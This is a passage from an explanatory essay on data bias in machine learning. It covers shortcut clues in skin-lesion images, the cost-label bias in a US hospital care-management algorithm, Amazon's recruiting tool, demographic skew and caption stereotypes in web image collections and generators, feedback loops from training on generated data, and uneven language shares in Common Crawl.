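| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The top three have nothing to do with the patient. Image size probably indicates which camera or clinic a picture came from, and clinics differ in how many cancers they photograph. The researchers had resized all the pictures to the same dimensions, but a network could still predict the height of the originals. This may be related to a result from Rolf and colleagues, whose model did better on the other skin studies when they left out one that contained only benign lesions.

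Drenkow and colleagues tested how much small utilities, around 0.05, could matter in practice. They stamped an artificial mark on the images and varied how closely it followed the diagnosis. They trained models on these images, then tested them on images where the mark always pointed to the wrong answer. At utilities like those of the real properties, AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since real clues are rarely so easy to see and rarely reverse completely.

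The tool also works on text and tables. Drenkow and colleagues searched 5,201 passages from medical records for clues that a model might use to recognise stigmatising language about patients. In two of three tasks, the medical specialty was a stronger clue than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black.

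G-AUDIT can test only properties that somebody has recorded, so it would have missed the chest drains. Olesen and colleagues' method is better suited to finding those because it starts from the model's errors. G-AUDIT also can't determine whether a clue is legitimate. Age affects the risk of skin cancer, for example, so a doctor has to judge whether a model should use it. Finally, the tool measures links between a property and the diagnosis, and doesn't check whether groups of people are missing from the data. Skin colour has a utility of zero in the table, which means it gave no information about whether a lesion was malignant, but a dataset with hardly any dark skin could get the same score.

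## A hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

A dataset can include every group, contain no misleading clues like the chest drains, and still produce a biased model if the developers train it to predict the wrong thing. The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They could trace the cause of the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later medical records, whereas Buolamwini and Gebru saw only the errors of finished products.

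### Who got extra care

Health systems used the algorithm to help choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and better-coordinated treatment. Because places are expensive, health systems want to give them to the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the ones with the greatest needs. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

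The algorithm took a patient's insurance claims for one year, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs, but not race. It used these to predict the cost of the patient's care in the following year, and this prediction was the risk score. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients with scores above the 97th percentile automatically qualified for enrolment. If a patient scored above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent the patient's doctor some background information and asked the doctor to consider the programme.

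Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified only as White, using records from 2013 to 2015. All were insured. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

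### Right about cost, wrong about illness

The algorithm predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked whether patients with the same score had similar costs in both groups would have found almost no bias. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* also says that the model would have passed conventional tests of validity.

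But less was spent on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average. If a Black patient and a White patient are equally ill, the White patient will probably cost more, so an accurate prediction of cost ranks the White patient higher. A Black patient generally has to be sicker to get the same score. More accurate cost predictions would not remove this error.

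Comparing average bills would not have exposed the problem either. Black patients in the sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with 1.9 active conditions against 1.2. They also needed different care, with a larger share of their costs coming from emergency visits and dialysis and a smaller share from surgery and specialists.

The study does not establish why Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work or children, and that race may affect how doctors treat patients and how much patients trust them. They cite a trial that randomly paired Black patients with Black or White doctors. The patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when the doctor was Black.

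### Changing the ranking and changing the label

To measure the gap, the researchers simulated a correction. They compared the White patient just above the cut-off with the Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the two patients at the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

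The 46.5% is not a forecast of what a better algorithm would select. The swaps use illnesses from the year the algorithm has to predict, and they only give White patients' places to Black patients, so a sick White patient below the cut-off never gets in.

Retraining gives a more realistic figure. Obermeyer and colleagues used two thirds of their data to train three new models that differed only in the label. The first predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest in the remaining third of the data.

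| Label | Black patients among those selected | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of selected patients who were Black, yet the patients selected accounted for almost as much avoidable cost. For a hospital that cared only about preventing expensive emergencies, avoidable cost would have been the best of the three labels. In a podcast interview, Williams (2024), *Untangling AI Bias with Dr. Ziad Obermeyer*, Obermeyer similarly argues that predicting cost is a poor way even to save money, because it finds people who already get plenty of care and misses those whose neglected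 illnesses will be expensive later.

The number of chronic conditions is still a proxy label, and if doctors diagnose fewer of Black patients' illnesses, 26.7% may be too low.

Doctors made up for only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the worst predicted health at each score.

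The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same patients, inputs and training process but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

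### More patients with the same label

More records of Black patients would not have had this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a hospital spends $2,000 a year on each illness of a White patient and $1,500 on each illness of a Black patient, and nobody's health changes from year to year. A model is trained to predict this year's spending, its label, from the patient's number of diagnosed illnesses and last year's spending. The training data contains 900 White patients and 100 Black patients.

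Last year's spending predicts this year's perfectly, so training puts all the weight on it and none on the diagnoses.

| Invented patient | Illnesses | Last year's spending | Score with the cost label | Score with an illness label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 6 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 6 |
| Black | 6 | $9,000 | $9,000 | 6 |
| Black | 8 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 8 |

If the programme admits everyone who scores $12,000 or more, White patients need six illnesses to get in and Black patients need eight. Suppose the developers add 800 Black patients to make the groups equal in size. The model's error was already zero in both groups, so training on the new records doesn't change the model, and the requirements stay at six and eight illnesses. If the developers instead keep the original 1,000 patients and use the number of illnesses as the label, training puts all the weight on the diagnoses. Patients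 with six illnesses then get the same score regardless of race.

The choice of inputs matters too. If the developers kept the cost label but removed last year's spending from the inputs, the model would have to assign everyone the same cost per illness, and it would rank patients correctly by accident. This would be harder with real claims, because procedures and medicines also indicate how much care someone received. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* studies the choice of inputs in the same care programme. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) cites research showing that when a label is biased, removing selected inputs can improve predictions of the true outcome.

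### Who is in the data and what it records about them

A dataset can include everyone it should and still have a bad proxy label, so this problem differs from representation bias. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared the two by altering the training data but not the test data in seven public datasets. They either removed some or all of a disadvantaged group or changed some of its positive labels to negative, for example by recording high-earning women as low earners. They measured how much more often the model correctly identified positive cases in the advantaged group than in the disadvantaged one.

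The table gives this gap in percentage points for five of their eight comparisons, averaged over ten runs.

| Disadvantaged group and task | Data unchanged | Group removed | 20% of its positives relabelled | All its positives relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, high income | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Women, disease on chest X-rays | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| People with dark skin, skin conditions | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
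| Non-White people, employment | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Black defendants, not reoffending | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

Relabelling a fifth of the high-earning women did as much damage as removing every woman from the training data. Removing the group significantly widened the gap in only two of the eight comparisons, the first two in the table. The X-ray result agrees with the experiment by Larrazabal and colleagues, in which networks trained without women did worse on women.

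A plausible reason is that a model with no examples of a group applies what it learned from other people, which often works. False labels train a model to treat the group differently, but only if the inputs reveal who belongs to the group. Ceccon and colleagues found that relabelling did the most harm where the other inputs predicted group membership almost perfectly. In the employment and reoffending data, where they predicted it poorly, even relabelling all the positives made no significant difference. The hospital algorithm also did not use race, but it used past costs, which reflected the difference in spending.

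In six of the eight comparisons, leaving a group out altogether gave a smaller gap than including it with false labels on a fifth of its positives. Most of these differences were within the variation between runs, so they are weak evidence for leaving anyone out. The comparison also favours the conclusion that labels matter more, because turning every positive into a negative is much more extreme than the damage in most real records. The researchers also treated the original labels as correct, although records of reoffending depend on whom the police arrest.

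### Amazon's recruiting tool

Developers can also use people's past decisions as the label, and the model then learns any prejudice behind those decisions. Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the usual example, but the public evidence on it is limited. The original account, Dastin (2018), *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, is a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources.

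Starting in 2014, a team at Amazon built 500 models for particular jobs and locations that rated applicants from one to five stars. Amazon trained the models on résumés it had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 it had realised that the tool did not treat men and women applying for technical jobs equally. The tool gave lower ratings to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon made the programs neutral to the terms it had found, but they could still have discriminated in other ways. It had disbanded the team by early 2017.

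Dastin does not report what the models learned to predict. In most retellings, they learned to predict Amazon's past hiring decisions. If so, a shortage of women would not by itself create a penalty. The word "women's" would count against applicants only if Amazon had hired people with that word on their résumés less often than otherwise similar people. But if the models looked for résumés resembling those Amazon already had, the shortage of women could explain the penalty, and adding women's résumés might have helped.

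Goodman favours the explanation by resemblance in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union. The commentary attributes the lower scores for women's colleges to how few Amazon engineers had "presumably" attended them, which is a guess. The Reuters report gives no error rates or example scores that could settle the matter.

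Besides being biased, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were close to random, which the sources also gave as a reason for shutting it down. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations.

### Label choice as data and as design

Obermeyer has described the hospital algorithm's fault as both a data problem and a design problem. The 2019 paper recommends changing "the data we feed the algorithm", but also calls the choice of label perhaps the most important decision in developing an algorithm. In testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) blamed a "subtle-seeming choice in the AI's design". The abstract of Obermeyer's talk *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions for Millions* attributes the problem to the algorithm's objective function, meaning the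 quantity it is trained to predict.

Other researchers classify label bias differently too. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* lists it under "model definition and design" and uses the cost algorithm as its example. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* treats label bias as a kind of measurement bias, and so as a fault in the data.

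Both descriptions fit, because a label is part of the data but somebody has to choose it. As Obermeyer told the senators, no dataset contains a variable called "future health needs", so developers have to predict something else. For anyone trying to fix a model, it matters more whether a better label is available. The manufacturer of the hospital algorithm could build one for 3.7 million people from data it already held. The cost figures were not wrong, and the developers could correct the mistake by choosing a different label.

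The problem in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example is harder to fix. If a company's only record of job performance is a set of skewed ratings, it has no better measure for the model to predict and will have to collect new data.

### Label choice since 2019

The company's response to the study became less open over time. In his interview with Williams, Obermeyer recalled that its engineers were glad to learn of the problem and helped build a less biased version. He blamed the later change on the company's legal and risk departments, which he thought feared lawsuits.

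He and his colleagues also drew on the study to advise health organisations to list the algorithms they use, identify exactly which variable each one predicts, decide whether it is the right variable, and then check performance for each group of patients. Most organisations he had worked with did not even have such a list. In June 2026 he returned to the subject in another podcast, KFF's *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, which covered how far the health care industry had come since the study.

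Researchers have since developed ways to compare labels before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* tests a measure called AEquity on the same three candidate labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions). A racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. This kind of comparison can only help if someone has recorded a better label.

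Without a better label, developers may try to correct the existing labels by reweighting the data or adjusting the loss function. According to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, these methods rely on strong assumptions about how the bias got into the labels, and those assumptions may be false. The paper proposes replacing the model's inputs with ones based on an explicit rubric instead.

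Runquist (2026) argues in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care AI* that health systems are adopting AI faster than they are building the oversight needed to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government is narrowing its requirements. Runquist wants hospital leaders to demand more information from vendors, and provides a checklist to use before buying a tool and sample clauses for the contract. Most of the evidence behind this advice concerns bias against Black patients, and much less is known about other groups.

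## Web images, their captions and the stereotypes models learn from them

Unlike the developers of the hospital algorithm, who knew which records it had learned from, people who train models on web images usually have only a vague idea of what the images show, because the collections are too large for anyone to look through.

### Where the pictures come from

*No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) was an early attempt to work out which countries pictures came from, using web addresses and surrounding text. About 45% of the ImageNet pictures that the researchers could locate came from the United States, which matches the figure that Suresh and Guttag cite. In Open Images, a newer collection of 9 million pictures, they could locate about 2 million. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and six countries in North America and Europe supplied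 60%.

The researchers then asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find web pictures of a bridegroom, among other things, from a community they identified with. A network trained on ImageNet often labelled these bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour, and others as cloth, an academic gown or a vestment. When the researchers mapped which parts of a picture had most influenced the answer, the map highlighted the face in every case they examined, even though the labels suggest that the clothes misled the network. A second network, trained on Open Images, recognised American bridegrooms with high confidence but was much less consistent on those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. On some other categories it did about equally well everywhere.

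The obvious explanation is that the training data had too few pictures of Indian weddings, but Shankar and colleagues did not check this by retraining the networks with more of them. Their volunteers also found the test pictures through web search, which relies partly on image classifiers. The search may have left out the pictures that are hardest for software to classify, in which case the real gap was larger.

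Newer collections are far bigger but still uneven. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, searched the captions of about 400 million web pictures for country names. China came first with 1.78 million pictures, followed by France, the United States and India. The collection may still be skewed toward the United States, since the caption of a photograph taken in Ohio rarely names the country. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia had few pictures relative to their populations. Fewer than a quarter of the pictures with "China" in the caption showed a person, compared with 36% for the United States.

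Girrbach and colleagues cite four studies from 2024 and 2025 as evidence that models trained on such data work less well for much of the world's population. The example of bridegrooms mistaken for chain mail is from 2017, however, so it doesn't show how often a current model makes that mistake.

### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M pairs each picture with its alt text, the description a website's author attaches to it. Until recently, estimates of who appears in the collection came from small samples or the text alone. Girrbach and colleagues labelled all 376 million pairs that were still online when they collected their copy.

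A detection program drew a box around every person it found, 277 million in total. The researchers dropped boxes with a side under 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels did not reliably agree with human ones below that size. That left 199.9 million people in 107.5 million pictures. Three models that can answer questions about pictures then labelled 3 million of the boxes as male, female, mixed or unclear. The researchers picked 100,000 boxes on which all three models agreed, though they accepted two out of three for some of the mixed ones. They trained a smaller classifier on most of these boxes and ran it on the whole collection. They did the same for seven racial or ethnic groups, starting from 7 million boxes they had found through caption keywords.

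On pictures held back from training, the classifiers were right 97.2% of the time for gender and 87.4% for race. These figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because the held-back pictures were also ones on which the three models agreed. A better check used 648 pictures that two people labelled by hand. The gender classifier never mistook a man for a woman or the reverse, but it sometimes guessed from the clothes when the person was mostly hidden and the human labellers had chosen "unclear". For race, agreement between the classifier and the humans was 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and agreement between the two humans was 0.65. The race classifier is therefore about as reliable as a second person, but neither is very reliable. The labels describe how people look to others, not how they identify, and they have no category for non-binary people.

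The classifier labelled 42% of the boxes as men and 35% as women. It labelled 28% as White, about four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. It could not assign a race to more than half of the boxes, so those labelled White made up more than half of the rest. A second web collection, CC12M, had a similar make-up.

### Captions with crime words

Girrbach and colleagues also looked up every picture whose caption contained one of 63 words connected with crime. For each group they compared its share of these pictures with its share of the collection, leaving out pictures with mixed or unclear labels:

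change = (share of pictures with crime words / usual share) − 1

| Group | Change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

A change of +206% means Middle Eastern people appear about three times as often as you would expect from their numbers. Because the collection contains so many White people, they are still the largest group in these pictures, outnumbering Black people by roughly two to one.

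A picture whose caption contains a crime word does not necessarily show a criminal. The list includes "thief" and "terrorist", but also "arrest", "corruption", "prosecution" and "battery", so some of the pictures probably show victims, lawyers or, in the case of "battery", phones. Even if every caption is accurate, the collection as a whole could be skewed, for instance if news sites illustrate crime stories with pictures of some groups more than others. These distinctions make little difference to what a model learns if it receives only the pictures and the captions.

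Most other measures gave similar results. Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women and 40% for Middle Eastern people. Hate speech was an exception, as a detector gave higher scores to captions of pictures of women, many of them pornographic. However, its makers had trained it specifically to find hatred of women and immigrants.

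### How far the captions predict the model

Girrbach and colleagues used what is known about the collection's contents to check how closely two kinds of model, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, reflect them. CLIP turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, and training makes a picture's list similar to its own caption's list and unlike those of other captions. Stable Diffusion draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt.

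They used 2,261 words for social roles, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", plus a second list of 356 words that included many adjectives. For each word, they measured the bias in the data by co-occurrence, meaning how often the word appeared with each gender. They took all the captions that contained the word, kept those whose pictures showed only women or only men, and calculated:

data bias = pictures of women / (pictures of women + pictures of men)

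For CLIP, they compared the word's list of numbers with those of many pictures of men and women:

CLIP bias = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / spread of the similarities

For Stable Diffusion, the researchers used the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the word, collected up to 100 pictures that each showed one clearly male or female person, and calculated the share that showed women.

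They then drew the straight line that best predicted the model's bias from the data's bias. A statistic called R-squared measures how good such a line is:

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the line / squared errors of always guessing the average)

R² is 1 if the line predicts every word perfectly and 0 if it does no better than guessing the average for every word. For CLIP, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71 depending on which pictures of men and women the researchers used, and it was highest with pictures from LAION-400M. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, it was 0.64 and 0.63. These values are the basis for the main result that co-occurrence predicts 60–70% of gender bias in these models.

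R² measures how well the data predicts differences between words, not the size of the bias. Suppose the pictures for three jobs show 40%, 50% and 60% women, and a generator draws 20%, 50% and 80%. A straight line predicts the generator's output perfectly, so R² is 1, even though the generator has tripled the skew. The result therefore does not mean the data causes 60–70% of the bias and the model the rest.

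The result is also a correlation, since nobody changed the captions and retrained the models. Some of it may have other sources. Stable Diffusion processes prompts with a text component from the original CLIP, which was trained on data that its developers never published. The gender classifier sometimes relies on clothing, so it may share some of the stereotypes the researchers were trying to measure. Still, given a correlation of 0.8 across more than two thousand words, I think the models probably absorbed these associations from the captions.

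The result covers only gender, and mostly social roles. The tests on race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not White. Nearly all the crime words were associated more with men in both the data and CLIP, but the strength of a word's bias in the data only weakly predicted its strength in CLIP.

Fitting a curve instead of the straight line raised R² by only one to three points. The bias that co-occurrence doesn't explain could still come from the data indirectly. A word that seldom appears with men may often appear with other words that do, and language models can pick up associations from neighbouring words in a similar way. The training procedure may also contribute, but testing that would have required training CLIP from scratch.

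The effect of a dataset can also depend on the model. Girrbach and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Birhane and others compared CLIP-style models trained on LAION-400M with those trained on a successor containing 2 billion image-caption pairs. With the larger dataset, some large models became 65% more likely to label Black men "criminal" and 69% more likely to label Latino men that way, while some smaller models became less likely to use the label.

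### Whether image generators exaggerate the skew

Girrbach and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew mostly men even for many words whose pictures showed mostly women. People worry more often about bias amplification, where a generator exaggerates an existing skew. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) asked why amplification should happen when training rewards a model for matching its data.

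They measured it for 62 occupations. If T is the percentage of women in the training pictures for an occupation and G the percentage in the generated ones, then:

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

In the paper's main example, women appear in 25% of the training pictures of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. The skew, measured as the distance from an equal split, grows from 25 percentage points to 40, an amplification of 15 points. Stable Diffusion amplified the skew by an average of 12.57 points across occupations and four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer".

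But the prompts differed from many of the captions, which stated the person's gender. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training pictures of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. Pictures whose captions just say "mechanic" therefore show men more often than the full set does, and a prompt that just says "mechanic" resembles those captions. For engineers, women appear in 40% of the pictures whose captions state a gender and in 10% of the rest, the same share as in the generator's pictures.

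Captions differ from prompts in other ways too. "President" in a caption often means the president of a company or a basketball team, whereas Stable Diffusion generated images of heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues removed these differences step by step.

| Comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
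| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because more than half of the captions state the person's gender, and a generator told to draw a woman nearly always does. Among captions that don't state gender, the amplification was 2.05 points, which is a fairer estimate and still small. Some amplification also remains unexplained in the other comparisons. With both restrictions in place, it was 1.11 points for prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for those beginning "A portrait photo of". The calculation also leaves out occupations whose skew changed direction, such as any that went from mostly women to mostly men.

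This explanation traces the bias to training pairs whose captions don't mention gender, rather than to the model, but it doesn't help a person who types "engineer" and gets nine men out of ten. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble what users type. Their argument may also apply to the 60–70% result, because Girrbach and colleagues counted every caption that contained a word, including those that stated a gender, and then used prompts that did not. Counting only captions that don't state a gender might predict Stable Diffusion's output better.

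### Rebalancing the data for CLIP

Changing the data and retraining is a more direct test. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained more than 150 CLIP models, most of them on a billion picture–text pairs each. An algorithm dropped about 10% of the pairs so that men and women appeared equally often and no occupation appeared more often with one than with the other.

In a second version of the data, the algorithm also removed the link between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases, because such objects can connect occupations to gender indirectly. Even if half the pilots in the data are women, CLIP may connect pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery, and machinery appears with men in other images.

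The researchers measured the model's default gender, meaning whether it leaned towards "man" or "woman" for ordinary pictures that gave no reason to choose either. They also measured how strongly it linked occupations to one gender.

Balancing the data reduced both the model's tendency to default to one gender and its links between gender and occupation. The default depended mostly on what the model had seen last. Balanced data had a large effect on it even when used for only the final 10% of training, so a developer could repair a finished model with little extra training. The occupational links changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last, so a short repair at the end had much less effect on them. Removing the link between gender and objects helped with the default but made the occupational links worse, probably because the algorithm could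 not satisfy so many conditions at once.

The researchers also trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on 10 billion examples from better-filtered data, with and without balancing. They showed the model one picture of a man and one of a woman and asked which person had a given occupation. The table gives the largest difference for any occupation between how often the model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, on three sets of test pictures.

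| Test pictures | Original data | Balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

On FairFace, the model chose one gender 69% of the time before balancing and 65% after. The improvement is real but modest, given that gender and occupation were supposed to be unrelated in the balanced data. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is worthwhile but insufficient, and recommend balancing from the start of training and also changing the model.

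The experiment doesn't establish where the remaining bias comes from. The algorithm relied on automatic labels for gender and occupation, and any labeling mistakes would leave some of the old links in place. It also could not remove links through objects that nobody had listed.

Balancing did little harm to accuracy. It made the ordinary CLIP models better at classifying objects and worse at matching pictures to captions. The researchers traced both effects to the algorithm's removal of many pictures of people. With SigLIP and the better-filtered data, every accuracy measure rose slightly. It is still unclear whether balancing would do as much for race, and Girrbach and colleagues listed the question as future work in 2025.

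### When models learn from generated pictures and text

The web now contains many model-generated pictures and texts, and developers collect some of them to train new models. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, a minority disappeared from the data because its members stopped using the product. Training on generated data can make a minority disappear even if its members keep using the product.

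Chance is one way a group can disappear from the pictures. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a collection and each new model learns from 100 pictures that the previous one drew. The chance that none of the 100 shows the group is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If none does, later models have no examples of the group and cannot bring it back. Real collections are much larger, so chance alone would remove groups slowly, unless they were very small.

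A group's share can also shrink because each model slightly favors the typical. If each model shows a group 10% less often than its training data does, the group's share falls to 35% of its original level after ten rounds. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found in *Data Feedback Loops* that the amount of amplification depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. In the earlier nurse example, a model that always writes "she" would eliminate male nurses in one round, while one that writes "she" nine times in ten would keep them.

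Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) ran such chains in *Fairness Feedback Loops*. In one set-up, each image generator learned only from pictures made by the previous generator, and in another, each classifier learned from the previous classifier's labels. The generators eventually converged on the majority, and the harms appeared even when the original data was unbiased. When a chain combined both processes on CelebA, the celebrity collection, accuracy dropped by 15% and the minority group vanished.

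New human material keeps arriving on the web, so a chain in which each generator learns only from its predecessor is harsher than what happens there. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested a milder case in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* They took 2.8 million captioned web pictures and replaced 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of them with pictures Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions. They then trained CLIP models three times on each mixture.

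As the share of generated pictures rose, the model's success at finding the right picture for a caption differed less between men and women and more between age groups. The gap between lighter and darker skin stayed the same. Half of the comparisons showed no clear trend. In a separate test of two captioning models, the skin colour of the person in the picture became easier to infer from one model's captions, even when they didn't mention it, but not from the other's.

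One possible reason is that the real pictures were already about as skewed as the generated ones. In a labelled sample of the original collection, 3,166 pictures showed people with lighter skin and 318 showed people with darker skin. Stable Diffusion also tended to blur faces when it drew several people, which may have kept the models from learning much about gender or age. Better generators may not blur faces, so it would be unwise to count on this effect. The experiment also covered only one round and kept the human captions, so the data still included the people they mentioned.

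For text, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small language model over five rounds. They first trained it on 27,752 short biographies written by people, with equal numbers from 28 professions, and then on biographies the model wrote itself. In one version, the model continued real biographies from their opening words. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples. They either kept training the same model from round to round or restarted each round from an earlier version of it.

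In the bias test, the model was given real biographies and had to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse and physician. The gap is the difference in accuracy between biographies of men and biographies of women, averaged over professions with larger differences weighted more heavily.

| Training text | Gap at the start | Highest gap | Gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
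| Human biographies throughout | 13.18 | 13.18 | 12.57 |
| Completed by the model, same model continues | 13.18 | 20.37 | 19.38 |
| Completed by the model, restart each round | 13.18 | 18.34 | 17.92 |
| Written whole, same model continues | 13.18 | 18.82 | 13.45 |
| Written whole, restart each round | 13.18 | 19.66 | 18.90 |

The human-text control makes this fairly convincing, since more training by itself did not widen the gap. In the second row of the table, the gap had grown to 15.84 after one round, when the model's score on a general knowledge test had barely changed. Proskurina and colleagues therefore warn that bias can grow before the usual signs of damage appear.

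The pattern is less regular than their summary suggests. In the fourth row the gap ended almost where it began, but by then the model scored no better than guessing on the knowledge test, so the recovery is not a good sign. The gaps for single professions also swung widely. In one version, the gap for nurses went from 8 points to 49 and then to 12 in consecutive rounds. The model has only about half a billion adjustable numbers, and a much larger one might behave differently.

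According to earlier work that Proskurina and colleagues cite, keeping enough human data in the training set can prevent or slow this kind of decline. In simulations by Wyllie and colleagues, choosing the examples in every round so that all groups stayed represented also reduced the harm. That method requires knowing which groups the people in each picture belong to. For a web collection, this means using automatic labels like those for LAION-400M, including racial labels, on which even two people often disagree.

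## Languages and dialects that are scarce in training data

Developers gather text for language models from the web much as they gather captioned pictures. The best-known public source is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages whose staff acknowledge that it has always leaned towards English. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), the translation company RWS's test of language models, lists 30 languages with their share of the pages in a March 2026 crawl and their number of first- and second-language speakers. The table shows twelve of these languages. Its last column divides each language's share by its number of speakers, scaled so that English is 1.

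| Language | Speakers, millions | Share of pages | Pages per speaker, English = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | over 1,500 | 41.06% | 1 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 1.6 |
| Chinese (simplified) | 1,100 | 4.99% | 0.17 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.30 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 4.2 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.06 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.02 |
| Basque | 0.75 | 0.049% | 2.4 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 3.8 |
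| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% | 0.005 |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% | 0.008 |
| Fijian | 0.35 | 0.0001% | 0.01 |

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how many web pages it has. Tamil and Basque have the same share of web pages, although Tamil has more than a hundred times as many speakers. Tagalog's share is tiny because people in the Philippines mostly write for the web in English. Pages per speaker matter for judging whether the web is fair to a community, but a model learns from the total amount of text. Icelandic has many pages per speaker, but English still has about a thousand times as many pages overall.

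The smallest language shares in the crawl are rough estimates because software guesses the language of each page. It probably undercounts languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, such as Khmer and Tigrinya. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) introduces a test of such software on web text in 109 languages. AI companies also rarely publish the mix of languages in their training data, so the crawl is only a stand-in for it.

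### Translation quality and share of the web

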